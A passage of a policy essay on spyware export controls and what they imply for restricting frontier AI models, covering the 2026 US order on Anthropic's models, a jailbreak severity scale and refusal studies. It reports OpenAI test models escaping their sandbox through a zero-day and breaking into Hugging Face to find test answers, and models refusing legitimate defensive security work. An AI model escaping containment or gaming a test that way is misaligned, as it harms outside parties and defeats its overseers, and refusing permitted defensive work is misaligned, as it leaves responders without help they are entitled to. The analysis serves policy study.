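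The most serious technical objection was that the controls covered tools that find flaws and generate exploits automatically. Bratus and colleagues agreed that researchers should be free to exchange exploits, but argued that they increasingly needed to exchange these tools as well. The two-step definition protected individual exploits better than the tools that could produce many of them. Frontier models have made this objection more important, because defenders now want access to a general exploit generator for the same reasons that companies restrict it.

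Bratus and colleagues proposed controlling "exfiltration software" instead, meaning software that sends data out of a computer without the informed permission of its owner or user. This definition would cover FinFisher, which has to send the data it collects back to its operator, but not an exploit that only opens a calculator. The proposal fits the human rights purpose of the controls better than the 2013 wording because it describes the harm to the victim rather than the technique of breaking in. However, it would not cover a tool that encrypts or destroys a victim's files without sending them anywhere.

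## The exemptions for defenders, and whether the controls limited the spyware trade

The Wassenaar states kept the definition of intrusion software from their 2013 controls but amended the rules around it. They did not exempt vulnerability reporting until December 2017. The United States, which had dropped its draft rule in 2015, had no controls on intrusion software in force until March 2022.

### Two rounds of negotiation

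Many of the almost 300 comments on the US draft objected to the control entries in the international text, according to the Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021). They argued that the entries covered too much and that the one on technology could cripple legitimate research. Rewriting only the US draft would have left those entries in place, and it would not have helped HP in Japan.

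In a letter of 1 March 2016, Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker proposed eliminating the control on technology for developing intrusion software and holding further talks about the rest (quoted in Maurer, 2016, *Internet Freedom and Export Controls*). She could not predict the outcome because all 41 members had to agree (Washington Tariff & Trade Letter, 2016). Maurer thought major revisions were not feasible because most members had already put the 2013 text into their own law.

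That December, the members refused to change the technology entry but narrowed the entries for equipment and software. Those entries had covered tools that generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software. They now covered tools for its "generation, command and control or delivery". A laboratory program that studies captured malware by exchanging messages with it communicates with intrusion software but arguably doesn't command it, so the new wording may not cover it.

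Accounts differ on when this narrowing happened. The Federal Register, Hinck's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (2018) and others list it among the changes of 2017. But the new wording already appears in slides that the Wassenaar Arrangement produced in December 2016, and its *Summary of Changes* (2017) lists only new notes to the software and technology entries. Jim Langevin, a congressman who had campaigned against the controls, also mentioned the narrowing after the 2016 meeting, calling it needed but insufficient in his office's *Langevin Statement on Wassenaar Arrangement Plenary Session*.

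Katie Moussouris, one of two industry experts advising the US delegation, told SecurityWeek that they had already expected to return the next year (*Cybersecurity Industry Remains Concerned Over Wassenaar Arrangement*). In December 2017 the members compromised by keeping the technology entry that the United States had wanted to eliminate but exempting two activities from it.

### The exemptions and the earlier test cases

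The two exempt activities are "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response". The first means reporting a vulnerability to, or analysing it with, people or organisations "responsible for conducting or coordinating remediation", for the purpose of "resolving the vulnerability". The second means "exchanging necessary information on a cybersecurity incident" with those who have the same responsibility. Another note preserves national authorities' right to check compliance.

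Unlike the 2013 definition, these exemptions depend on who receives the information and why.

The members also exempted software "specially designed and limited to provide" updates or upgrades. The exemption applies only if the owner or administrator of the receiving system authorises the update and the updated program is neither intrusion software nor a tool for controlling it.

| Case | 2013 wording | After the changes |
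|---|---|---|
| FinFisher's control console | Needs a licence | Needs a licence |
| Explanation of an exploit, sent privately to the maker of the flawed software | May need a licence | Exempt |
| The same explanation, sent to a researcher with no part in the repair | May need a licence | May need a licence |
| Automatic updater | Probably needs no licence | Exempt if it meets both conditions |
| Commercial penetration-testing tool | May need a licence | May need a licence |
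| Unpublished program specially designed to generate exploits | Needs a licence | Needs a licence |

The exemptions resolved the most worrying case, in which a researcher privately reports a flaw to a software maker. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022) confirm that a US researcher needs no authorisation to send a foreign vendor an exploit and its explanation, even if nobody plans to publish them. The bureau also counts the organisers of bug bounties, which pay researchers for reports, among those who may coordinate repairs. On that reading, HP could have passed on flaws from its hacking contest without a licence. Japan still interprets the text for itself, but the text now explicitly exempts vulnerability disclosure.

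Grant Willcox, the student who had bypassed Microsoft's EMET toolkit, would have gained less. He could have sent his explanation to Microsoft, because it maintained the toolkit. But he also wanted comments from experts abroad, and the bureau's guidance excludes recipients who aren't responsible for making a repair. US rules separately exempt research meant for publication, but that would not have helped with the exploits his university had forbidden him to publish.

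The update exemption does not cover FinFisher's fake software updates. Even if a deceived victim agrees to install one, the device then contains intrusion software, so the second condition is not met.

The exemptions helped least with exploit generators, which Bratus and colleagues thought researchers increasingly needed to exchange. The exemption for repairs covers technical information, but a generator is software, so a researcher who privately sent one to a colleague abroad would still need a licence, even if the two were working on a repair.

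### License Exception ACE, step by step

The United States dealt with part of that problem in October 2021, when the Bureau of Industry and Security published a rule that adopted the amended controls and created License Exception ACE (Authorized Cybersecurity Exports). A licence exception lets exporters send a controlled item abroad without applying for a licence if the export meets certain conditions, and the exporter has to judge whether it does.

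An exporter first checks whether the item is controlled. The rule does not control exploits, published software or the information exempted in 2017. Penetration-testing tools with working encryption generally remain under older encryption rules. ACE applies to what the bureau calls "cybersecurity items", mainly the equipment and software for generating, commanding or delivering intrusion software, the related technology, and systems for monitoring national-scale networks.

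Whether ACE applies also depends on the destination. It never covers embargoed countries, which the bureau places in groups E:1 and E:2. Group D contains other countries of concern. Subgroup D:1, for national security concerns, includes China and Russia. Subgroup D:5 contains countries under a US arms embargo.

The exporter then considers the recipient. For tools related to intrusion software, the rules are as follows.

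| Recipient outside the embargoed countries | Can the exporter use ACE? |
|---|---|
| Government body of any Group D country | No, with narrow exceptions for Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan |
| Private recipient in a D:1 or D:5 country | Only if it is a US company's subsidiary, a financial firm, an insurer or a medical institution, or if the export is for vulnerability disclosure or incident response |
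| Anyone else | Yes |

Finally, ACE does not apply if the exporter "knows" or has "reason to know" that someone will use the item to affect the "confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of information or systems without permission from the owner, operator or administrator. This condition distinguishes a penetration tester, who has permission, from a criminal who may use the same tool in the same way. The 2013 definition did not make that distinction.

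Suppose a US company sells an exploit generator that falls under the controls. It can use ACE to supply a private security firm in France, unless it has reason to expect misuse. It can also send the tool to a private software maker in China to help fix a particular flaw. But it needs a licence if the Chinese company only wants to improve its security in general, because the bureau does not count that as vulnerability disclosure.

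The controls are looser for information than for tools. A researcher can send an explanation of a flaw to a government agency in a Group D country without a licence if the agency is responsible for repairing it, because the 2017 exemption applies to any type of recipient. Sending the agency a controlled tool for delivering an exploit would normally require a licence.

In the bureau's examples, a US security professional may train the incident-response staff of a corporate partner in a D:1 country under ACE. The trainer needs a licence if officials of that country's government attend and might receive controlled tools.

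### What changed in 2022

The bureau received only 12 comments on the 2021 rule and issued a final version in May 2022. The changes were mostly clarifications (Federal Register, 2022). The bureau added examples to the definition of a government user and made clear that the favoured private recipients, such as banks and hospitals, are not government users. It also specified that a utility, transport service or arms supplier counts as partly government-owned if a government controls at least 25% of its voting shares or can appoint most of its board.

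The final rule also closed two gaps. An exporter could have avoided the condition on intended use by adding encryption to a tool and relying on the separate exception for encryption products, so the bureau added the same condition to that exception. It also corrected a drafting error that had let exporters send digital traces of certain break-ins to anyone in Cyprus, Israel or Taiwan, when the bureau had meant to allow this only for police and courts.

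One company objected that checking whether a researcher was acting for a government would discourage cross-border collaboration. The bureau agreed that exporters would sometimes have to check, but kept the requirement so that Group D governments could not get the tools through intermediaries. Other commenters wanted to exempt routine sharing of exploit information that was unrelated to a particular repair. The bureau replied that much of the activity they described was not controlled, and promised more guidance.

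The bureau expected the rule to produce 170 extra licence applications a year, at a total cost of $2,520. In 2015, Google had predicted that the earlier draft would require thousands of applications from Google alone. The estimates are for different rules, but the difference suggests that the exemptions removed most of the paperwork that had alarmed companies.

The cost estimate still understates the burden, because it covers 84 hours of filling in forms but not the work of finding out whether a form is necessary. The bureau also had no export data for the new entries, so 50 of the 170 applications rest on a rough assumption. The law firm DLA Piper, in *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021), expected ACE to be useful for only a narrow subset of exports because it depends so heavily on the facts of each one.

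### Hacking Team's licence

The controls' effect on spyware makers is best documented in the case of Hacking Team, an Italian company. According to Privacy International's *Hacking Team’s Global License Revoked by Italian Export Authorities*, Italy's economic ministry cited human rights concerns and used a "catch-all" power to require the company to get permission for every export, before the EU-wide controls took effect. Hacking Team then warned its contacts in the government and security agencies that this requirement could destroy the company.

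Hacking Team came under looser supervision after the EU added spyware to its control list. The controls began in January 2015, and that April the ministry gave the company a global authorisation to sell in 46 countries without seeking further approval. The countries included Azerbaijan, Egypt, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan, according to Help Net Security's *Hacking Team’s global export license revoked*. They also included Bahrain, where the alleged use of FinFisher had helped to prompt the controls.

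In July 2015 an intruder published about 400 gigabytes of Hacking Team's data, which revealed clients in more than 20 countries. The ministry revoked the global authorisation at the end of March 2016, citing "changed political circumstances" in some of the company's markets. Democracy Digest's *Hacking Team penalized for Regeni murder* quotes a Financial Times report that links the timing to a dispute between Italy and Egypt over the murder in Cairo of the Italian researcher Giulio Regeni.

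*Italy's Hacking Team has license to sell abroad curbed* (2016) reports that after the revocation Hacking Team could still apply for a licence for each sale, and that its spokesman expected approvals outside the European Union. Licensing let Italy stop individual sales. Within a year, Italy twice changed how far it used that power, while the control list stayed the same.

### FinFisher and the vendors outside the Arrangement

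FinFisher's makers operated in more than one country, and Maurer cites Gamma's actions in Switzerland as a reminder that companies are likely to look for favourable jurisdictions. But a licence requirement can still expose a vendor's managers to prosecution. In 2023, prosecutors in Munich charged four former managers of FinFisher companies with selling spyware to Turkey without the necessary licence, years after the alleged sale. FinFisher had become insolvent the year before, during the investigation.

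Israel, home to several leading spyware companies, is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, but Israeli law automatically adopts the Wassenaar lists, so its vendors were still subject to controls. Hinck reports that Israel tried to define intrusion software more rigorously in early 2016, but substantially reduced its licensing requirements a few months later. Italy was a member, yet it approved sales to Bahrain in advance. Membership therefore matters less than how a government decides on license applications.

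The spyware trade persisted after the exemptions. In 2026, the Atlantic Council observed that some states had never joined the Wassenaar Arrangement, others enforced its restrictions loosely, and vendors moved when one country tightened its controls. India joined in 2017 as the 42nd member.

### Separating the controls from other pressure

Governments and victims have used other measures against spyware companies, so a vendor's decline is not necessarily evidence that the Wassenaar controls worked. Export controls limit what a company may sell abroad. The US Entity List instead restricts a named foreign company's purchases, because suppliers need a licence to send it US technology. The Commerce Department added NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus spyware, to the list in November 2021. Financial sanctions are stricter and bar US citizens and companies from most dealings with a target.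 The US Treasury imposed them on the spyware group Intellexa and its founder in 2024.

The EFF opposed export controls on software and preferred lawsuits, which need no licensing authority. In *Now Can We Please Just Stop Trying to Ban Software?*, it described representing an Ethiopian-American targeted with FinFisher's spyware. The case against Ethiopia failed in 2017, when an appeals court ruled that the country had immunity. WhatsApp had more success suing a vendor, NSO. In 2025 a US jury ordered NSO to pay about $168 million for attacks on WhatsApp's users. The judge later cut the award to about $4 million but prohibited NSO from targeting WhatsApp.

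None of these measures required spyware to be on the Wassenaar list. In the United States, their effects are also hard to separate from those of the intrusion-software controls, which took effect only four months after NSO's listing.

A better test would use records of refused licences and abandoned sales. Maurer noted in 2016 that little market data existed and suggested requiring companies to notify governments even of exports that needed no licence. Without such records, the cases show only that the controls gave governments a way to block sales and prosecutors a charge to bring. They offer little evidence that the controls greatly reduced the trade, although sales that a vendor never attempted would leave no public trace.

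### What carries over to AI models

The Wassenaar states needed four years to exempt defenders, and the United States needed eight to put a rule with those exemptions into force. Open-weight AI models trail closed ones by about four to seven months, so an exemption that took even one year might give defenders the restricted model only after attackers had a free equivalent. Restrictions on AI therefore need to include exemptions from the first day. Companies can revise their terms faster than 41 governments can revise their controls, and company vetted-access schemes already serve much the same purpose as ACE.

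The exemptions would also have to cover tools, not only information. A frontier model can generate exploits, so an exemption like the one from 2017, which covers only information, would not help a defender who had no access to the model. ACE is the better precedent because it covers both. Its condition about the owner's permission also suits AI, since a model's developer can ask customers for proof that they may test a particular system.

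The spyware controls rely on sales and ongoing support, which open-weight models don't require. A spyware company signs a contract with a government agency, installs the product and supports it afterwards. Officials can question the company about its customer, and a customer that loses support may soon have outdated spyware. Once a model's weights are published, there is no sale for officials to review, and the US rule on intrusion software doesn't apply to published software. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* describes Chinese models as an alternative supply that US export controls cannot reach.

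The developer of a closed model has more control than an export licence provides. ACE depends on what the exporter knows or has reason to know at the time of export. After that, the exporter may never learn how the customer uses the tool, whereas the developer of a hosted model can check each request.

The US rule would require few of these checks. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, running penetration-testing software for a foreign client from a server in the United States is not an export. By the same reasoning, a foreign customer who uses a model on a US server receives the model's output but not the model. The rule doesn't control that output if it is an exploit, though it might if it is a complete tool for delivering exploits. A government that wanted to restrict hosted models would therefore need a different rule.

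The Atlantic Council compares spyware with AI because in both industries it is hard to verify who is behind an account. The comparison is only partly convincing. Hacking Team dealt with state security agencies and would almost certainly have known who they were, so its sales depended more on whether the company and Italy were willing to let them go ahead than on whether it could identify its customers. An AI developer may be willing to refuse an abusive government but unknowingly accept its front company, which applies from a friendly country.

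A customer who is refused can also find a substitute more easily in AI than in the spyware trade. A government that could not buy from Hacking Team had to find another vendor, negotiate a contract and retrain its staff. Someone whom Anthropic or OpenAI turns away can download an open-weight model the same day.

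## Government export controls on AI models in 2026

The US rule on intrusion software doesn't cover a foreign customer who uses an AI model on a US server. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used a different power to restrict this kind of access. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 without a licence. Anthropic had released both models three days earlier, Fable 5 with safeguards and Mythos 5 with fewer restrictions. On the night of the order, Anthropic cut off access to both models for all customers, including Americans.

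### A private letter and a rule about nationality

Lutnick's order was an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for exports that may not have needed one before. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has often used these letters to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. This one covered every foreign national in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's account of the letter, carried by News Times (2026).

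The order also covered "deemed exports". US rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country. For example, giving controlled designs to an Indian engineer on a temporary visa in California counts as an export to India. US citizens and lawful permanent residents are not foreign persons under the rules.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) notes that the order applied even to the company's own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. It could have blocked connections from abroad, but a user's location doesn't show their nationality.

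The problem was smaller for Mythos 5, because Anthropic already knew which organisations were using it. But vetting a firm doesn't establish the nationality of every employee who uses its account. The order also affected the US National Security Agency (NSA), which was using the latest Mythos model.

### From suspension to release

| Period in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | General public | Vetted Glasswing partners |
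| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | Approved organisations |
| From 1 July | General public, with stricter safeguards | Approved US organisations, with others to follow |

On 26 June Lutnick removed the licence requirement for a list of organisations that wanted Mythos 5, around 100 of them according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*. The exemption included "their foreign national employees", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), so nobody had to check each employee's nationality.

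Fable 5 stayed blocked, although it had more safeguards than Mythos 5. The government evidently trusted known users of a less protected model more than it trusted safeguards that had to work against everyone. The exemption covered only organisations on the government's list, unlike License Exception ACE, whose conditions any exporter can read and apply.

Meanwhile, Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier to screen requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the reported bypass in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless programming requests. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards and, in Anthropic's words, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

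If CAISI also thought this of the old safeguards, its verdict supports Anthropic's view that the suspension was unnecessary. However, the only source for the verdict is Anthropic's account, which gives no scores or test conditions.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Riegler and colleagues say the release came with conditions on detecting security risks, working on standards and reporting malicious activity. Anthropic also promised designated agencies earlier access to its most capable models, technical staff to help with testing, and prompt notice of serious safeguard failures.

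### What the government feared and how Anthropic replied

According to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Lutnick wrote of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. He did not explain in the letter what these users would do with the models.

One official gave Axios a more specific account in *Scoop* (2026), saying that another company had claimed it could bypass the safeguards and that Anthropic had refused a request to pause the release. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within weeks. This is the argument for a head start, with government systems protected first.

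The other company was Amazon, whose researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic replied that this gave an attacker nothing new. In its tests, Opus 4.8, GPT‑5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic.

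If Anthropic described its tests accurately, they are good evidence that the reported results added little uplift. They are weaker evidence about the bypass itself. Its finders tried the technique only on simple flaws, but it might also work on difficult ones, where few public models match the abilities of Fable 5's underlying model. Anthropic maintains that the technique exposed no such abilities, but the public can't check this because neither side has released the evidence.

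The government's account also has gaps. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that he attributed the technical assessment to CAISI, which has published no evaluation of the incident. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it, which would mean officials changed their minds within three days.

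### A scale for safeguard failures

A jailbreak is a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. After the controls ended, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

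An assessor scores the jailbreak on four measures:

- Capability gain: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
- Breadth: how many kinds of target or attack it works on.
- Ease of weaponization: how little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

The total sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise but not lower. But if capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0. As Riegler and colleagues summarise the test, the gain is zero if a public tool gets an equivalent result in a reasonable time, in an equivalent harness and without extra expert help.

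Capability gain is an attempt to measure marginal uplift. A jailbreak that helps an attacker find a flaw counts as no capability gain if a public model finds the same flaw just as reliably, however alarming the flaw is.

The baseline changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in a widely used logging library that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell just before then would have scored highly, assuming no other tool could find it. It would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. As open-weight models improve, more failures of closed models' safeguards will score zero for the same reason.

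By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would also score zero. The company is therefore proposing a standard under which it would have won the June dispute, which is a reason for someone else to do the scoring. A zero for capability gain also ends the assessment without requiring anyone to consider breadth, so a broad jailbreak demonstrated only on an easy flaw could be rated harmless. Assessors can avoid this by trying the technique on harder targets before giving a zero.

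*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes that CAISI and the NSA reproduce each reported jailbreak and test it on models from across the industry. The agencies would also assess whether the jailbreak unlocks something already available, and whether the technique still works over a long conversation or an extended task, which matters for attacks that need many steps. An independent test like this would have addressed the main factual question in June, which was how much Fable 5 gave an attacker that other models did not.

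### Is access to a model an export?

The legal basis for the order was also in dispute. Export rules control the release of technology, and a user of a hosted model receives text, not the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2016 statement that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that the bureau had published three opinions treating remote use of software as outside the controls. Congress was considering a bill to let the bureau regulate remote access, which suggests the bill's sponsors thought the bureau lacked that power.

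Distillation may be the government's best counterargument. If a foreign laboratory can train a good copy of a model on its outputs, selling access gradually transfers the technology. The Harvard essay compares this to selling compiled programs, which the deemed-export rule excludes even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from them. The comparison is legally reasonable but may understate the practical danger, since some distilled models now perform very well. However, the order applied to all foreign users, including those who asked ordinary questions and were not copying the model.

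The order's scope was a second problem. One of the provisions Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in specific countries, including China and Russia, but the order also covered Canadians and Britons. Mayer Brown accepted that Mythos 5's reported abilities gave the government some factual basis for concern, but found no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on those grounds.

In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the law sets for controls on emerging technology. They also asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability. Kessler told the House committee that an is-informed letter did not need the interagency review that licence applications get.

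Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The government withdrew the controls a week later, which restored access but left in place its claim that it had the authority to impose them.

### A voluntary framework with a threat behind it

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, directing agencies to set up a voluntary framework for testing frontier models before release. Developers could give the government access up to 30 days in advance and work with it to choose trusted partners for early use. Accounts differ on whether the 30 days come before public release or before release to those partners. The order expressly created no licensing requirement.

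In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's ... Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026), Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration has in effect started licensing models anyway. He points out that the framework is still secret, so outsiders don't know which models it covers or whether it prevents companies from sharing models with other governments.

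Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* presents his case more fully. On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still blocked, OpenAI limited its new GPT‑5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this bad news and said the company had planned an open launch. In July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for wide release.

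A company might accept a short delay to get useful testing or maintain good relations, so OpenAI's compliance alone doesn't prove coercion. But Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the pathway in the executive order. A developer that expects an export order if it refuses has little practical choice. Conner's description is therefore fair, although the system has no formal licence and no published rules that a company could appeal to.

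Conner accepts that the action against Mythos 5 may have been justified, and he wants Congress to give the government a temporary power to stop dangerous releases, with disclosure and court review. Anthropic also supports such a power if the process is transparent and based on technical facts. The dispute is mostly about who decides, on what evidence, and how a company can challenge the decision.

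A 30-day review gives defenders little time. Commey's model assumes that selected defenders take an average of 4.8 months to turn access into working protection, which implies about a 19% chance of doing so within 30 days. The review may be more useful for testing safeguards, which can take days or weeks, than for repairing software worldwide.

### What a national control can do about foreign weights

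Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 while the US government was blocking Fable 5. The US order had no power over Z.ai, a Chinese company, and anyone could download GLM-5.2, including the foreign nationals whom Anthropic had to exclude. Danny Jenkins, chief executive of the security company ThreatLocker, told Nextgov that the controls restricted only organisations that "desperately need to test their systems and code".

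GLM-5.2 performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models from February, so it was no substitute for Mythos 5. For 18 days, the order therefore kept stronger cyber capability from any attacker who could have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards or got into a vetted account. But it also kept that capability from defenders, including, at first, the partners who were meant to have a head start with Mythos 5.

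A government can influence foreign open-weight models mainly before publication, by limiting sales of advanced chips and trying to prevent distillation. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Once the weights are public, the United States could forbid American firms to host or use a foreign model. Law-abiding companies would comply, but an attacker could still run the model on a private machine or one rented abroad.

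Controls on American open-weight models also face legal obstacles. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, sees only a narrow path for federal regulation after recent rulings. It is unclear whether model weights count as speech, but Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, would build free-speech protections into any licensing system either way.

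Restrictions can also increase demand for substitutes. After the June order, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) compares this to satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny GPS to others in a crisis, and Europe, though an ally, built its own system, Galileo. Few countries can afford to train a frontier model, so the paper recommends open-weight models as one form of insurance, but it warns that Beijing could restrict future Chinese models too.

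### China's draft controls and the talks with Washington

Two months after that warning, on 16 October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. By contrast, the American order stopped foreigners from using models that stayed on Anthropic's servers.

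The draft would do little to restrict the open-weight models that attackers already have. It exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and it offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

For future models, even a simplified licence gives Chinese officials a chance to refuse or delay a release, which no American rule can do to Z.ai or Moonshot. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect. If Beijing saw strong hacking models as a danger to its own networks, it could slow their release more effectively than Washington could. The provisions for open source suggest that it doesn't currently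 intend to.

In September the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). After meeting President Xi in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. An incident channel might help if someone used a Chinese model in a serious attack on American systems, but the talks so far give no good reason to expect Chinese companies to withhold model weights.

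### Withholding a discovery instead of a model

In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to their AI's findings about weaknesses in cryptography now in use, but customers kept access to the models. The companies told the US government about the weaknesses. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), they said they were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

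This is closer to the usual practice of reporting a flaw privately than to Project Glasswing. Defenders lose one piece of information and can still use AI for their other work. But replacing a cryptographic method across banks, phones and government systems can take years, so the weakness may have to stay secret much longer than one that a browser patch can fix. Meanwhile, other researchers and models look for the same weakness. US officials urged organisations to switch to newer methods faster, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

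The New York Times reported that the NSA had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies' statement did not announce a pause.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser objected to slowing the research in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026). She supports careful disclosure but argues that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If a foreign team is close to the same result, an American pause would give that team time to reach it first. A pause would also slow the search for weaknesses in the new methods that organisations are being urged to adopt.

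## Defenders left outside the restriction

The fifth premise of the argument for restriction is that excluded defenders lose less than the public gains from preventing attacks. A restriction can hurt defenders in three ways. A hospital may not qualify for the strongest model. A security analyst may find that the public model's safeguards block legitimate work. A company that relies on a hosted model may suddenly lose it, as Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 in June 2026. More precise safeguards would help the analyst but not the hospital, and admitting more defenders would not protect anyone from a government order to switch the model off.

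### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. An AI agent attacked and broke into its systems between 9 and 13 July 2026. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset exploited two weaknesses in the software that processes datasets, which let the agent run code on one of the company's machines. The agent then collected login credentials and moved into several internal systems.

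The agent turned out to be OpenAI's. OpenAI (2026) said on 21 July that it had been testing the hacking ability of several models, including GPT‑5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype. It had reduced their refusals and turned off the classifiers that normally block high-risk requests. The models were supposed to have no direct internet access, but they found a zero-day vulnerability in the software they used to install packages and got online through it. They then broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

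Hugging Face had to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked requests containing the attacker's real commands and exploit code because, in Hugging Face's words, they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The company then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which kept the credentials mentioned in the log inside the company, and did in hours what it said would usually take days. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face later named the commercial models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work".

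The case shows that safeguards can block a legitimate responder in a real emergency, and that an open-weight model some months behind the frontier can be good enough to replace the blocked one. It doesn't show how often this happens. It is also weak evidence of harm, since Hugging Face didn't attribute any further damage to the refusals in its disclosure. Switching models would have been much harder for a regional hospital, because Hugging Face had suitable hardware and staff who work with AI models every day.

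The contrast between a restricted defender and an unrestricted attacker can also mislead. OpenAI had turned off the attacking models' production safeguards, so the case is not evidence of how well access restrictions stop outsiders. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own infrastructure before an incident. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly warns against assuming that response tools will work on real attack material.

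OpenAI added Hugging Face to its vetted-access programme after the breach. Anthropic already had a programme that reduced the safeguards on Opus for approved users, but Hugging Face didn't say in its disclosure whether it had applied. Hugging Face might have avoided the refusals if it had joined a vetted-access programme before the breach.

### How often safeguards block defensive work

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured refusals on 2,390 requests from a US student competition in which teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models studied, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and the open-weight Llama 3.3, refused 12.2% of the requests, although every request came from a defender.

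| Task | Share of requests refused |
|---|---|
| Hardening a system against attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malware | 34.3% |
| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Analysing logs | 0% |

Hugging Face was also analysing a log, but its log was full of real attack code. The contents of a request evidently matter more than the name of the task.

The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest. But the meaning of the whole request predicts refusal much better than such words do. Given one refused and one accepted request, a classifier that knew only whether each contained such words or a claim of authorisation would identify the refused one about 57% of the time, barely better than guessing. A classifier that used a numerical representation of each request's meaning would do so about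 83% of the time. Developers therefore can't solve the problem just by removing a few words from a filter.

The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they were authorised, and 11.6% of the others. Students who said this might have been asking for riskier things, so the researchers reworded the refused requests to remove the claims. The refusal rate across the same set of tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. The claims probably led to more refusals because attackers also make them when they try to trick a model. Anyone can claim to be authorised and the model can't check, which is a good argument for verifying users outside the conversation, as vetted-access programmes do.

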